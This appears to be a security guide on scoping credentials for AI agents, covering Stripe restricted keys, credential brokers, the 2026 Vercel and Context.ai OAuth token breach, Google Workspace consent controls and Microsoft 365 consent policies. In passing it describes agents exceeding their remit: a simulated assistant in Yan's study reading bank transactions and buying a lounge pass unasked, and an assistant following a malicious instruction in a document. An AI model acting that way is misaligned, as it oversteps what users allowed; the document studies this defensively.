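| `GET /v1/customers/{id}` | Opens a customer's record | `customer_read` | No |
| `POST /v1/invoices/{id}/send` | Sends an invoice to the customer | `invoice_write` | No |
| `POST /v1/invoices/{id}/void` | Cancels an invoice | `invoice_write` | No |

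1. List the API calls that the task needs. If an older version of the agent uses a secret key, Stripe's request log shows which calls it has made. The log may be incomplete, because an agent can choose different calls tomorrow, so the company should also work out the list from the task.
2. Map each call to the smallest permission that allows it. Here both calls need `invoice_read`. The agent does not need `customer_read` to name the customers, since Stripe's invoices already contain their names and email addresses.
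3. Create one key for each agent and environment. The company first makes a key called `invoice-summary-test` in a sandbox, Stripe's separate area for testing, and makes `invoice-summary-live` once the test key works. If something goes wrong, it can revoke the agent's key without stopping its billing system.
4. Limit the resources and the lifetime. Every other permission stays at None. Stripe cannot restrict a key to unpaid invoices, so the agent's tool has to request only those. The steps for creating a Stripe key do not include an expiry date, which means that a named person should have a date in the calendar for replacing it.
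5. Keep the key out of the model's context and out of files that the agent can read. The company stores it in a secrets vault, a system for holding credentials, and lets only the invoice tool fetch it. The model calls `list_unpaid_invoices` and receives invoices, never the key. The tool should run under a different user account from the agent, or on a different machine.
6. Confirm that Stripe refuses a forbidden call. In the sandbox, the company uses the key to list invoices, which should work, and then to void a test invoice and open a customer record, which should both fail. In the live account it should try only the customer record, because if the key were too broad, a test of voiding would cancel a real invoice.
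7. Log what the agent does. Stripe's log for this key should show only reads of invoices, and a refused call deserves a look. Microsoft recommends that the operator's own records also name the person who gave the agent the task and link each action to the service's log.
8. Rotate and revoke. To rotate a key, the company creates a new one, switches the tool over and lets the old one expire, for which Stripe allows a delay of up to seven days. After a leak it should expire the key immediately. Microsoft advises practising revocation before an incident, and a sandbox is a safe place to do it.

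The fifth step is often the hardest. GitHub recommends storing tokens in environment variables and restricting access to configuration files. This protects the tokens from other people who use the same computer, but a coding agent usually runs as the same user as the developer and can read both the variables and the files. Some programs require the token in their configuration file, as GitHub notes of Windsurf, a code editor. Exasol's *Security and guardrails*, written for a database product, likewise warns that the MCP client's configuration contains credentials in plain text.

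An administrator can make it easier for colleagues to create GitHub tokens with limited permissions by sharing a link that fills in the permissions and lifetime on GitHub's form, for instance read access to code for 45 days. A colleague who follows the link still chooses the repositories, but doesn't have to work through a long list of permissions.

If the accounts team later asks the agent to send reminders, its key will need `invoice_write`, which would also let the agent void invoices or collect payments. The company could instead have a person send the reminders, or put another program between the agent and Stripe.

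### Vaults and brokers

A vault stores credentials, and a broker uses them on an agent's behalf. The agent holds only a reference, such as the name `stripe-invoices`, which is useless at Stripe. A request to send a reminder would go through these steps:

1. The agent asks the broker to send invoice 1042 using `stripe-invoices`.
2. The broker checks which agent is asking and whether its rules allow that agent to send invoices.
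3. It fetches the Stripe key from the vault, adds it to the request and sends the request to Stripe.
4. It returns Stripe's answer to the agent without the key.

The broker's rules can be narrower than Stripe's permissions. The broker could hold a key with `invoice_write`, forward requests to send an invoice and refuse all other write requests. It could also allow only one reminder per customer each week. The agent cannot bypass these rules by writing its own requests, because it has no Stripe key.

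*stripe-proxy*, an open-source program, keeps the real Stripe key and gives each client a substitute credential with read and write permissions for chosen types of resource. The program signs the substitute with the real key, so a client cannot add permissions without invalidating the signature. Stripe would not accept the substitute, so a client cannot bypass the proxy even by accident.

A broker that uses one powerful account for everybody loses each user's own limits, but a broker can also act with each user's rights. SecureAuth, which sells a gateway for agents, describes this setup in its instructions for connecting to Neon, a database host. Each user signs in to Neon once, and the gateway then acts with that user's rights, so that user's limits still apply. SecureAuth also warns that Neon's destructive tools are on by default. A company that installs the gateway and keeps the default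 settings protects the credential but still lets the agent delete whatever the user can delete.

The agent must also prove its identity to the broker. If it does so with a password in a file, the company has replaced one exposed secret with another. Otsuka and colleagues describe systems that check properties of the running program and then issue it a short-lived certificate. The certificate identifies the program but doesn't show whether its next request is sensible. According to Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference*, callers can avoid giving a database tool a password by supplying the name of a stored one in a field called `passwordSecretVersion`, or by having the tool use their own Google Cloud identity.

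A key grants the same access even when it is hidden. Stripe's *API keys* describes managed keys, which a hosting platform delivers to an application and replaces automatically, so the developer never handles them. These are secret keys with full access to the account, so an agent that can make the application send arbitrary requests would have full access too. A broker also doesn't protect another secret contained in the service's response unless the broker removes it.

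### What narrow keys cost

A key that is too narrow makes tasks fail. Stripe returns an error that names the missing permission, but the software using the key may not pass it on. Lago's billing software connects to Stripe and needs write access to six types of resource and read access to a seventh. Lago warns that a key without one of those write permissions will "silently break" payment collection or the notifications it depends on. A company could lose revenue for days before anybody noticed. For the invoice agent, the likely result is a missing summary, so starting with too little access does little harm. A payment system needs a full test before its key goes live.

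Using narrow keys also means managing more of them. Three agents that each use three services, with separate keys for testing and live work, need 18 keys, and somebody has to know what each one is for. A GitHub user can create at most 50 fine-grained tokens. GitHub suggests that anyone who needs more build a GitHub App, an application with its own identity, though building one takes more work. Supabase users can't change a token's permissions after creating it, so for each new requirement they have to create a new token and replace the old one.

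Some tasks cannot be done with a narrow credential. A fine-grained GitHub token cannot access several organisations at once, and outside collaborators cannot use one to contribute to an organisation's repositories. A contractor with two clients may have to choose between several narrow tokens and one classic token, or may only be able to use a classic token. GitHub says it intends to close these gaps.

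Other services began offering narrow keys only recently or are still introducing them. Until 2026, every personal access token at Storyblok, a content-management service, had full access to all of its owner's spaces, so a token made to publish articles in one space could also change billing. GitLab, another code host, is replacing its broad scopes with permissions for particular projects and types of resource. GitLab's *Fine-grained Personal Access Tokens (BETA)* describes this change as still in beta.

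Introducing restricted keys does not limit the keys that already exist. Paddle's *Permissions* explains that keys created at this payment company before 6 May 2025 still have unlimited permissions. Supabase's older tokens give access even to projects that their owner creates later. Storyblok is stricter and plans to revoke its unscoped tokens on 30 November 2026, according to its *Scoped Personal Access Tokens*. Customers will have to replace them, and any integration they forget about will stop working.

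If a service doesn't offer narrow keys, an administrator can still create a separate account with few rights for the agent, so that even a key with full access to the account can do little. If the service doesn't offer limited accounts either, the remaining choices are to use a broker with strict rules or to keep the agent off the service.

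## Vercel, Context.ai and Google Workspace: one employee's consent

On 19 April 2026 Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, disclosed that an intruder had entered its internal systems and read secrets belonging to some of its customers. A Vercel employee had connected an AI product from another company, Context.ai, to a work account in Google Workspace, Google's mail, calendar and file service for organisations. An intruder at Context.ai then obtained the token for that connection. The token had been issued when the employee approved a consent screen, whereas PocketOS had created its Railway token by hand.

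### How the intruder reached Vercel's customers

The product was AI Office Suite, which Context.ai launched for consumers in June 2025. People used it to build presentations, documents and spreadsheets with AI agents, and could also let the agents act in their other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

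The two companies' statements give this sequence:

1. In March 2026 an intruder entered Context.ai's environment at AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Context.ai hired the security firm CrowdStrike, informed one customer and closed down the environment and the consumer product.
2. Before the closure, the intruder "likely" took OAuth tokens belonging to some of the suite's users. Context.ai learned this only in April, partly from Vercel.
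3. The intruder used one of these tokens to get into Vercel's Google Workspace, as Context.ai puts it, or to take over the employee's Google account, as Vercel (2026) puts it.
4. From the Google account the intruder reached the employee's Vercel account, and from there an internal Vercel environment.
5. The intruder then listed and decrypted customers' environment variables.

Environment variables are settings that an application reads when it runs, and they often include API keys and database passwords. Vercel lets customers mark a variable as sensitive, which prevents anyone from reading it back. Vercel found no evidence that the intruder had obtained the values of sensitive variables, and it told customers to replace the secrets in all the others. Deleting a project would not be enough, because its secrets might still work in other systems. The employee's grant therefore put at risk services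 that neither the employee nor Context.ai had ever used.

Vercel has not published the number of customers affected. It first described "a limited subset" of customers, then found a small number of additional accounts. It also worked with GitHub, Microsoft and others to check the software packages it publishes, which many other companies build on, and found no tampering. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October.

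Neither company has explained how a token led to control of a whole account. If the token's scopes included reading mail, the intruder could have collected password-reset messages or sign-in links for other services, but this is a guess, because neither company has published the scopes. Google's access tokens last about an hour, so the intruder would have needed a refresh token for longer access. Shutting down Context.ai's servers would not by itself have cancelled either kind of token, because Google issues and revokes them.

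The companies attribute the incident to different failures. Vercel traces it to Context.ai, whose Google application may have exposed hundreds of users in many organisations. Context.ai replies that Vercel "is not a Context customer" and that Vercel's OAuth configuration appears to have let the employee grant such broad permissions. Both explanations can be true. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, called Context.ai a Vercel customer in a statement quoted by The Stack.

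### What outsiders have inferred

The Hacker News (2026) collected security firms' theories about how the attack began. Hudson Rock found that Lumma Stealer, a program that steals saved passwords, had infected a Context.ai employee's computer in February 2026. The stolen credentials included logins for Google Workspace and several developer services. The employee had been searching for cheats for the game Roblox, a common source of such infections. The infection could explain how the intruder entered Context.ai, but neither Vercel nor Context.ai has confirmed this.

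OX Security believes that the Vercel employee installed Context.ai's browser extension and signed in with the work account. Context.ai says only that the employee signed up for the suite. Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security found that the extension used its own Google application, which could read a user's Drive files. He also found that Google had removed the extension from its store on 27 March. Vercel told administrators to look for a different application, which makes the extension a less likely source of the stolen token.

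Nobody has established who the intruder was. Someone using the name of ShinyHunters, a known criminal group, offered the data for $2 million, but Google analyst Austin Larsen thought the seller was probably an impostor.

### The Workspace settings that decide such a case

A Workspace administrator can limit what employees grant to outside applications. As Google explains in its guide for administrators, each app can have one of four access levels:

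| Access level | What the app can request |
|---|---|
| Trusted | Data from every Workspace service, including restricted ones |
| Specific Google data | Only the scopes that the administrator lists |
| Limited | Data from unrestricted services only |
| Blocked | Nothing |

"Restricted" is a separate setting that applies to a whole service, such as Gmail or Calendar. Once an administrator restricts Gmail, only apps at the Trusted or Specific Google data level can access it. If no service is restricted, a Limited app can request almost as much as a Trusted one.

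For Gmail, Drive, Docs and Chat, the administrator can restrict only the scopes that Google considers high-risk. These include many read-only scopes, such as `gmail.readonly` and `drive.readonly`. Apps the administrator has not trusted can then still use lower-risk scopes, for example to open files the user picks individually.

Most apps have no access level because no administrator has looked at them. Google calls these apps "unconfigured" and offers three rules for them. By default, users may connect any third-party app, and the app may request data from any unrestricted service. The administrator can instead limit such apps to the name, email address and profile picture needed for signing in, or block them altogether.

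All these settings belong to A, the administrator's policy, and Google enforces them.

### Which settings would have stopped the grant

Vercel has not published its Workspace settings. Context.ai's description fits the default settings, which let an employee connect an unknown app to mail and files without any administrator seeing the request. It also fits a Workspace where an administrator had marked the app as trusted.

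Either of the stricter rules for unconfigured apps would have prevented the employee from giving Context.ai access to mail or files. Under the sign-in rule, the employee could still have created an account with the suite, but a thief would have gained little from the token. If the administrator had blocked unconfigured apps and let employees request exceptions, the employee could have asked for one. Someone at Vercel would then have had to decide whether a consumer product should have access to company mail.

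Restricting Gmail and Drive would have had much the same effect on those two services. It also works on old grants, because when an administrator restricts a service, Google revokes the tokens of apps the administrator has not trusted. If Vercel had done this in February 2026, a token the employee had created months earlier would have stopped working before the March intrusion. Google's rules for unconfigured apps describe only what happens when a user tries to sign in, so an administrator who tightens them should not assume that existing tokens will stop working.

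If Vercel had wanted employees to use the suite, the Specific Google data level could have narrowed the grant. An agent that builds presentations might need only the files that a user selects. But someone would have had to identify and list the necessary scopes, and the product might not have worked without the others. Blocking the app would have prevented the grant, but the administrator would have had to know about the app beforehand.

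An administrator who keeps the default can still look for such grants afterwards. Google's list of accessed apps shows each app's scopes and number of users, usually within 24 to 48 hours of authorisation. An unfamiliar app with one user and full access to mail is worth investigating. Google's "verified" badge is less helpful, because it means Google has reviewed the app's compliance with certain policies, but an intruder can still steal tokens from a verified app.

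Under the stricter settings, employees have to wait while an administrator judges apps that may be unfamiliar. Approving an app for one employee also approves it for everyone else in that person's organisational unit, a group such as a department. A later section describes how Microsoft 365 divides these decisions between users and administrators.

### Granular consent

The employee could also have granted less. Google's consent screen can show a checkbox beside each scope, so a user can let an app see a calendar but not a mailbox. Google calls this granular consent. It lets the user reduce G, the scopes on the token, even if the administrator has set no limit.

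Whether the checkboxes appear depends on the scopes that the app requests, according to Google's *How to handle granular permissions*. Google treats name, email address and profile as sign-in scopes and shows no checkboxes for them. It also shows none when an app requests a single non-sign-in scope on its own, since the user can refuse the request. When an app requests two or more non-sign-in scopes, or one together with sign-in scopes, checkboxes let the user choose which non-sign-in scopes to grant.

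Google announced granular permissions in 2018, but most users did not see them for years. In September 2021 Dropbox and Zoom still had all-or-nothing screens, as Balash, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, pointed out. Applications registered before 2019 could keep the old screen, while Google always uses the new one for more recent registrations. In 2025 and 2026 Google extended the checkboxes to much of what remained:

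- Google's January 2025 notice covers scripts that a user runs from the editor of Apps Script, its tool for automating Workspace.
- Google's February 2025 notice covers applications from before 2019 that combine an advertising API with another Google API, starting in the week of 1 May.
- Google's May 2025 notice covers Workspace add-ons that run on a developer's own server.
- Google's August 2025 notice covers published add-ons for editors such as Docs and Sheets. Google postponed this step twice, finally to the second week of December.
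- Google's November 2025 notice covers published web apps and Workspace add-ons written in Apps Script, from 7 January 2026.
- Google's January 2026 notice covers all Chat apps written in Apps Script, from 20 January.

These changes apply only to new grants. A user who accepted every requested scope in 2024 is not asked again, and the app keeps those scopes until someone revokes them. When Google introduced checkboxes for server-based add-ons, it made exceptions for administrators who install an add-on or update its permissions.

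Context.ai released its suite in 2025. If it registered the Google application for that launch, the employee probably saw checkboxes and ticked them all, unless Vercel had marked the app as trusted. Context.ai's phrase "Allow All" would then describe the employee's choice, although neither company has published the consent screen.

Checkboxes help less when a single scope covers more than an app needs. Li, Tian and Jin (2026), in *OAuthHub*, examined 62 apps from Google's marketplace and judged that 50 requested more data than they needed. They relied mainly on the apps' descriptions because they could not see the source code. In one example, an Uber feature finds travel plans in flight confirmations. It needs only those messages, but the Gmail API has no scope limited to them, so Uber has to request access to the whole mailbox. Users who want the feature have to grant that access.

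An app also cannot tell Google which scopes are essential, and Google treats them all as optional. It expects the app to check which scopes the user granted and turn off features that need the ones the user refused. An agent that skips this check may fail halfway through a task. Google tells developers not to ask for a refused scope again until the user clearly tries to use a feature that needs it, so that apps don't wear users down with repeated requests.

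### How an administrator's approval removes the checkboxes

An administrator who marks an app as Trusted also changes the consent screen its users see. Johannes Passing, who writes about Google Cloud, showed this in *Dealing with partial consent in Google OAuth clients* (2022), using IAP Desktop, a program for connecting to remote machines. At first, Google's screen had an empty checkbox for access to the user's cloud resources. After Passing marked the program as Trusted in the administrator's console, the checkbox disappeared, and the user could only allow or cancel the whole request. The change also exempted the program from Google's rule that users must sign in again from time to time.

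Granular permissions probably still do not affect apps that a Workspace administrator has marked as Trusted. Google's developer guide said so in a version from early 2025, though it added "at this time". Since then, Google's rollout notices have announced the permission checkboxes for more kinds of app, but not for trusted ones. An administrator can check this with a test account and any trusted app that requests two scopes.

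Suppose an agent requests access to mail, calendar and files, and employees can untick any of them. One employee allows only mail and calendar:

G = {mail, calendar}

The administrator later restricts Gmail and marks the agent as Trusted so that it keeps working. The next employee to connect it has to accept or refuse all three permissions. For anyone who accepts,

G = {mail, calendar, files}

The administrator wanted to approve the agent's use of mail, but also took away employees' ability to refuse it access to their files. The Specific Google data level would be a better choice. If the administrator listed only mail and calendar, no employee could give the agent access to files, even by mistake. Employees would probably also keep their checkboxes, because Google's exception mentions only trusted apps and those with domain-wide delegation.

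With domain-wide delegation, an administrator grants an app its scopes on behalf of everyone in the organisation, as Passing explains in *Consent screens and the impact of administrative controls* (2024). Users don't see a consent screen, so they don't decide what the app may do.

An organisation can automatically trust its own apps, so a developer who builds an agent for colleagues and tests it on a work account may never see a permission checkbox. The developer may not notice that the agent breaks when an outside user leaves one unticked.

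### Do people read and review what they approve?

People can understand a consent screen when someone asks them to look at it. Li, Tian and Jin showed 100 American participants requests from Zoom, Uber and Notability, a note-taking app. Between 91% and 97% understood that the app would get full access to the requested data. For each request, more than 40% said they would probably refuse. Fewer said so when the same app asked for less. For Zoom, the share fell from 42.5% to 12.0%.

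This is evidence that people can understand consent screens. But the researchers first asked participants whether they understood the request, which made them read it, and nobody had a task to finish or a real account at stake. The figures therefore probably overstate how often people refuse in practice.

The best evidence from real accounts is now history. In spring 2021 Balash and colleagues surveyed 432 Google users, then asked 214 of them to install a browser extension that listed the apps connected to their accounts. Of those 214 people, 143 had at least one third-party app, and they had six on average. Among these 143:

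- 33% could not remember authorising at least one of the apps they were shown.
- 49% had not known that at least one of the apps could reach their account data.
- 61% considered at least one app's permission unnecessary.
- 56% rarely reviewed the apps with access to their account, and 24% never did.

The apps had held their access for 285 days on average, and one for almost seven years. Some participants had deleted an app from their phone and assumed that this ended its access. Others trusted any app that used Google's sign-in page, as if Google had vouched for it. One of them wrote, "That it was okay since Google was allowing it".

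The participants were mostly young people with personal accounts, and many of the apps were games, so the percentages may not apply to employees who connect agents to company mail. The researchers also warn that people tend to exaggerate their own care, so true awareness may be lower. After seeing their lists, 95% wanted a reminder at least once a year. Balash and colleagues suggested that Google could also require regular re-approval or revoke access that an app no longer uses. Li, Tian and Jin report that most providers end an app's access only after six months without use, and some never do, so an agent that checks a mailbox every morning would not lose access this way.

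Another older experiment suggests that people pay more attention to permissions when they can compare options. *Influences of Displaying Permission-related Information on Web Single Sign-On Login Decisions* (2023) asked 200 participants to choose between ways of signing in to websites, such as Google or Facebook. They chose mainly out of habit and convenience until they saw which personal data each option would release. According to the companion paper, *Sign in with ... Privacy* (2022), 56 participants then changed their choice, 48 of them to a more private option. A consent screen for an agent rarely offers such a comparison, because it lists only one product's permissions.

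None of these studies covered employees connecting AI agents to work accounts. Newer studies involve agents, but most examine the prompts that appear while an agent works, not the earlier OAuth screen.

The options in such a prompt partly determine what people approve. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, built a system that offers limits with each approval, such as searching only one folder or sending files only to a named recipient. In a test with 16 people, participants chose a lasting permission with such limits 3.5 times as often as they chose the unlimited "Always Allow" in an ordinary system, and 15 preferred the new system. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of problems with how agents handled users' files. In 31 reports, the prompt did not make clear what would happen. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine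 but permits anything the script contains. In 80 reports, the user had switched prompts off altogether.

### Does asking more often make people careless?

In the OpenID Foundation's paper on agent identity, South argues that human approval cannot keep up with agents. One person might have dozens of agents that make thousands of decisions a day. South gives the example of a marketing analyst who asks an agent to move an advertising budget to where it will get the most clicks. The agent might make hundreds of API calls within seconds to pause campaigns, change bids and transfer funds. If each call needed approval, the analyst would soon approve them without reading, so more requests would mean less security.

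This is an argument about how agents are developing, not a measurement, but it is consistent with the high approval rate that Parkinson and colleagues cited for a coding agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns designers not to treat repeated approval as growing trust, since people may click "allow" out of habit or to meet a deadline. One practitioner refused several requests, then watched the agent try another method and could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusal.

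The most direct test gives a more complicated answer. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass. Yan compared three designs:

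| Design | Average prompts per person | Prompts for excessive actions that people approved |
|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| A model approves some actions and asks about the rest | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| The user sets rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 66.8% |

People who had set their own rules saw far fewer prompts than those who approved everything, yet they approved the largest share of the excessive actions. The number of prompts alone therefore does not explain careless approvals. These people had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk, though Yan's experiment does not test this.

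The experiment doesn't refute South. It took about eleven minutes, and fatigue may need weeks to develop. No real money or mail was at risk, and Yan later added some participants to the group with rules, without random assignment. Some of the excessive actions were harmless or even welcome. When every action needed approval, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling, so people were evidently reading at least some of the prompts. Even so, they approved many actions they had never requested, including 35% of the attempts to read their private messages.

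South proposes asking people less often and about larger decisions. A user could approve a goal, such as booking travel for a conference, and software would translate it into narrow permissions. An administrator could set a budget and a list of permitted data in advance, and the system would interrupt someone only for an unusual request. A later section examines a version in which company policy replaces the employee's consent screen.

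Fatigue from repeated prompts may have had little to do with the breach at Vercel. Nobody has reported that the employee faced repeated requests, and a single approval was enough. Showing fewer prompts would not have helped if the employee could still approve access to everything in one of them. A limit set by Vercel's administrator would have applied no matter how carefully the employee read the screen.

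## Microsoft 365: what a user may approve and what needs an administrator

Microsoft 365 gives organisations mail, calendars, file storage and Teams, a program for chat and meetings. Outside applications reach most of this data through the Microsoft Graph API. Entra ID, Microsoft's identity provider, signs employees in, shows them consent screens and issues the tokens. Each organisation has a tenant, its own area of Microsoft's cloud with separate users, data and settings. Until 2025, an employee in a tenant with default settings could let an outside application read mail and company files without asking anyone. Microsoft has since moved most of those decisions to administrators.

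### Delegated and application permissions

An application with a delegated permission acts for a signed-in user. An application with an application permission acts as itself, with no user signed in. The same name can exist in both types, and Microsoft uses `Files.Read.All` to show the difference:

| | Delegated permission | Application permission |
|---|---|---|
| Who the application acts as | The signed-in user | Itself |
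| What `Files.Read.All` covers | Files the user can open | Every file in the tenant |
| Who can consent | The user or an administrator, though some permissions need an administrator | An administrator |
| Do the user's own rights limit it? | Yes | No |

An administrator who reviews an agent's request therefore has to check the type of each permission as well as its name.

Application permissions suit jobs that do not belong to any one person, such as backing up every mailbox. An agent that acts for one user does not need them to keep working while that user is away. If the user approves the `offline_access` scope, which the consent screen describes as maintaining access to data, the agent can get refresh tokens and continue acting for that user.

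### The same permission for an administrator and an employee

Under delegated permissions, a Microsoft 365 application can do only what both its permissions and the user's rights allow, which is the intersection described earlier. Microsoft's *Configure permission for an application* gives the example of `User.ReadWrite.All`, which nominally lets an application read and update every profile in the organisation. If a personnel assistant had the delegated version and no other limits applied, it could read and update only the profiles that its user could.

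When a global administrator, who has the broadest role in the tenant, uses the assistant:

G ∩ U = {every profile} ∩ {every profile} = {every profile}

When an ordinary employee uses it:

G ∩ U = {every profile} ∩ {own profile} = {own profile}

The employee can use the assistant to correct a phone number in their own profile, but not to change a colleague's job title. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* says that an administrator who approves the assistant "makes a value judgment about the application, not about the user".

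The rule gives little protection when the user has broad privileges. If a global administrator runs the assistant and it follows a malicious instruction in a document, the assistant can alter every user's profile. Administrators can avoid this by running agents from an ordinary account.

With the application version of `User.ReadWrite.All`, Graph ignores the user's own rights. An employee who isn't allowed to change a manager's job title could ask the assistant to do it, and Graph would accept the request because the assistant may update any profile. Only the assistant's own software could prevent this, and a mistake in it would expose every profile.

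### Three people ask the same agent about salaries

Okta's salary test, described earlier for the engineer Charlie, also included two colleagues with greater rights. Alice, who plans compensation, may read everyone's pay, and Bob, who runs finance, may also change it. Okta registered the agent first as an ordinary service application and then with an identity of its own.

| Person | What the agent requested | Service application | Agent with its own identity |
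|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie | To read his own pay | Granted | Granted |
| Charlie | To read everyone's pay | Granted | Refused |
| Charlie | To read and change everyone's pay | Granted | Refused |
| Alice | To read everyone's pay | Granted | Granted |
| Alice | To read and change everyone's pay | Granted | Refused |
| Bob | To read and change everyone's pay | Granted | Granted |

The service application exchanged one token for another that it could use at the salary server. It was not using Microsoft's application permissions, but as with those permissions, the person's rights no longer limited what it could access.

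Both configurations gave Bob everything he asked for, so a test with his account alone would have missed the fault. A developer who tests a new agent from an administrator's account could miss it too. To find it, the developer has to sign in as someone with few rights and ask for something that person should not get.

In the working configuration, the server rejected Charlie's larger requests entirely. Those requests included permission to read his own pay, but the server returned an error instead of a token for that permission alone. An agent that always requests the maximum would therefore be useless to Charlie, which gives its operator a reason to request less.

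### Tokens that name both the user and the agent

In the working configuration, Okta's identity provider issued a signed statement that named Charlie as the subject and the agent as the actor. It also named the web application he had used to reach the agent. The statement expired after five minutes.

Microsoft has similar tokens for agents registered in Entra with an agent identity. Microsoft describes three arrangements:

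| Part of the token | Agent acts for a person | Agent acts as itself | Agent uses its own user account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject (`oid`) | The person | The agent | The agent's user account |
| Actor (`azp` or `appid`) | The agent | The agent | The agent |
| Type of subject (`idtyp`) | `user` | `app` | `user` |
| Where the permissions appear | `scp` | `roles` | `scp` |

Only the first arrangement records both a person and an agent. Under impersonation, the agent uses the person's credential and the service cannot distinguish the two. South warns that agents often work this way, which leaves nobody able to establish who did what. If an agent cancels a client meeting while impersonating an employee, the calendar's log shows that the employee cancelled it. If the token identifies both the employee and the agent, the log can show that the agent cancelled it on the employee's behalf. The service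 can also let the employee delete a file while refusing the same request from the agent.

A token that identifies the agent limits what the agent can do only if the service reads that identifier and has a rule for it. The rule must also use the right identifier. Microsoft's tokens can include the identifier of the agent's blueprint, a template from which an organisation creates agents. Microsoft recommends logging the blueprint's identifier but not using it to decide access, because a rule based on it would admit every agent made from that blueprint.

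In the third arrangement, the agent has its own account, much like a new employee. Microsoft calls this impersonation, although the account the agent impersonates is its own. The agent can do only what both the account's rights and the agent's delegated permissions allow. The rights of the person asking have no effect, so if Charlie and Alice both ask the agent for a file, it can open the file for both or for neither. The administrator therefore has to give the account only the rights that everyone who uses the agent may share.

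Agents with these identities cannot show an employee a consent screen. Trying to do so returns an error, according to *Agent On Behalf Of Oauth Flow* (2026), a record of changes to Microsoft's documentation. Someone has to authorise the delegated permissions beforehand, and the agent inherits them from its blueprint. From November 2026, ordinary users can create blueprints unless an administrator turns this off, according to Topedia Blog's *Control who can create agent blueprints in Microsoft Entra* (2026).

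### Which permissions an employee can still approve

Most outside agents, such as ChatGPT, still ask for consent when an employee connects them. The API's designer marks some delegated permissions as needing an administrator's consent, and no tenant can relax that requirement. The tenant's administrator can extend it to other permissions, block user consent entirely or leave the choice to Microsoft.

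Microsoft's setting is the default for new tenants, and Microsoft updates its rules automatically. It has tightened them three times:

| Rollout | What now needs an administrator | Permissions added |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-July to August 2025 | Access to all the files and sites a user can reach | 4 |
| Late October to late November 2025 | Mail, calendars, Teams chats and online meetings | 24 |
| Early June to early July 2026 | Contacts, tasks and the list of people relevant to a user | 8 |

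The policy blocked 20 or 24 more permissions in autumn 2025, depending on whether one counts four that cover older ways of connecting to a mailbox. Tobias Asböck, an engineer who exports the policy's contents, counted 20 in Topedia Blog's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy now blocks 20 additional permissions*. The later table in Topedia Blog's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy will block 8 additional permissions* gives the same November date for the other four. Microsoft's *Manage app consent policies*, in a version from before the 2026 change, also supports the total of 24. The figure of eight for 2026 is correct, although a copy of the announcement published by itelio has nine lines, because `Contacts.ReadWrite` appears twice.

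The total is therefore 36, but it excludes several permissions that matter for agents. `Mail.Send` lets an application send mail as the user, and `Files.Read` lets it read the user's own files. Under Microsoft's default rules, an employee can still approve both, and an agent with both could email the employee's files to a stranger. An administrator who wants to prevent this has to set a stricter policy. According to Microsoft's *Implement and configure consent settings*, Microsoft also sends requests it detects as risky to an administrator by default. However, an ordinary agent from a well-known company may not look risky.

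Microsoft exempts six popular mail programs, including Apple Mail and Thunderbird, so that employees can keep setting up mail on their phones and computers. An administrator can switch this exemption off.

### Which organisations and grants the changes affect

The changes affect only tenants that use Microsoft's managed setting. They do not apply to organisations that had already blocked user consent, adopted Microsoft's earlier recommendations or written their own rules (Microsoft, 2025). Those rules may be stricter than the new default or much looser. A company that wrote a policy in 2023 to let employees connect mail apps from verified publishers still allows that today, and has to update the policy itself.

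Microsoft promised in *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* (2025) that people who had already consented to an app could keep using it. A new user needs an administrator's approval, and so does an app that requests more permissions than before. Asböck found this with the scheduling service Doodle, which requests `Calendars.ReadWrite`. After the November change, new users could not connect Doodle, but a colleague who had connected it in October could still use it.

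This prevents many tools from failing at once, but it also leaves the oldest and least examined grants in place. By contrast, restricting a service in Google Workspace ends untrusted apps' existing access. If an employee gave an AI product access to mail in early 2025 and an intruder steals the product's refresh token now, Microsoft's new default will not stop the intruder. An administrator has to find such grants and revoke them. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft to Block Users Granting Third-Party App Access to User Sites* recommends a script that lists every delegated grant in a tenant, and suggests starting with those that individual employees made.

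According to the same article, the first change stopped employees from connecting ChatGPT to company files, and a cynic might conclude that Microsoft wanted its own assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, to be the only one with access. A kinder explanation is that Microsoft wanted to prevent employees from exposing files by accident. Both could be true, and the rule has the same effect on security either way. But an administrator choosing between Copilot and a competitor should know that the competitor needs an approval that Microsoft's rules for third-party apps do not require of Microsoft.

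### How an employee asks for approval

An employee can send a request only if the organisation has turned on what Microsoft calls the admin consent workflow. Without it, the employee reaches a screen that refuses access and has to find out whom to ask. Microsoft describes how the workflow operates:

1. A global administrator turns it on, names the reviewers and decides how many days a request stays open.
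2. An employee tries to connect an app, sees that it needs approval and sends a request from the same screen.
3. The reviewers get an email, if the administrator has enabled notifications, and find the request in Entra's administration site.
4. A reviewer can deny the request or block the app. Approving it requires a role that can consent to those particular permissions. Only a global administrator can approve a request for Graph application permissions.
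5. The employee gets an email with the outcome, or a notice that the request has expired.

Employees cannot look up the status of a request, and if an administrator turns off the reviewers' notifications, employees lose most of theirs too. Naming someone as a reviewer does not give them more rights, so a company can name reviewers who lack the role needed to approve anything. Requests sent to these reviewers wait until someone else handles them or they expire.

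Since September 2026, Microsoft has let staff with the AI Administrator role consent to delegated permissions for apps and agents, but not to application permissions (Asböck, 2026, *Permission update for the AI Administrator role in Entra ID*). This may shorten approval queues without involving a global administrator, though it also lets more people give outside apps access to the tenant.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Admin consent settings*, part of a template for configuring Microsoft 365, turns off employees' requests for administrator approval. That may suit an agency whose IT department chooses all the software. But if a company's staff regularly try new tools, they may instead copy documents into a personal AI account, where the administrator has no control over them.

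### One request, approved for everyone

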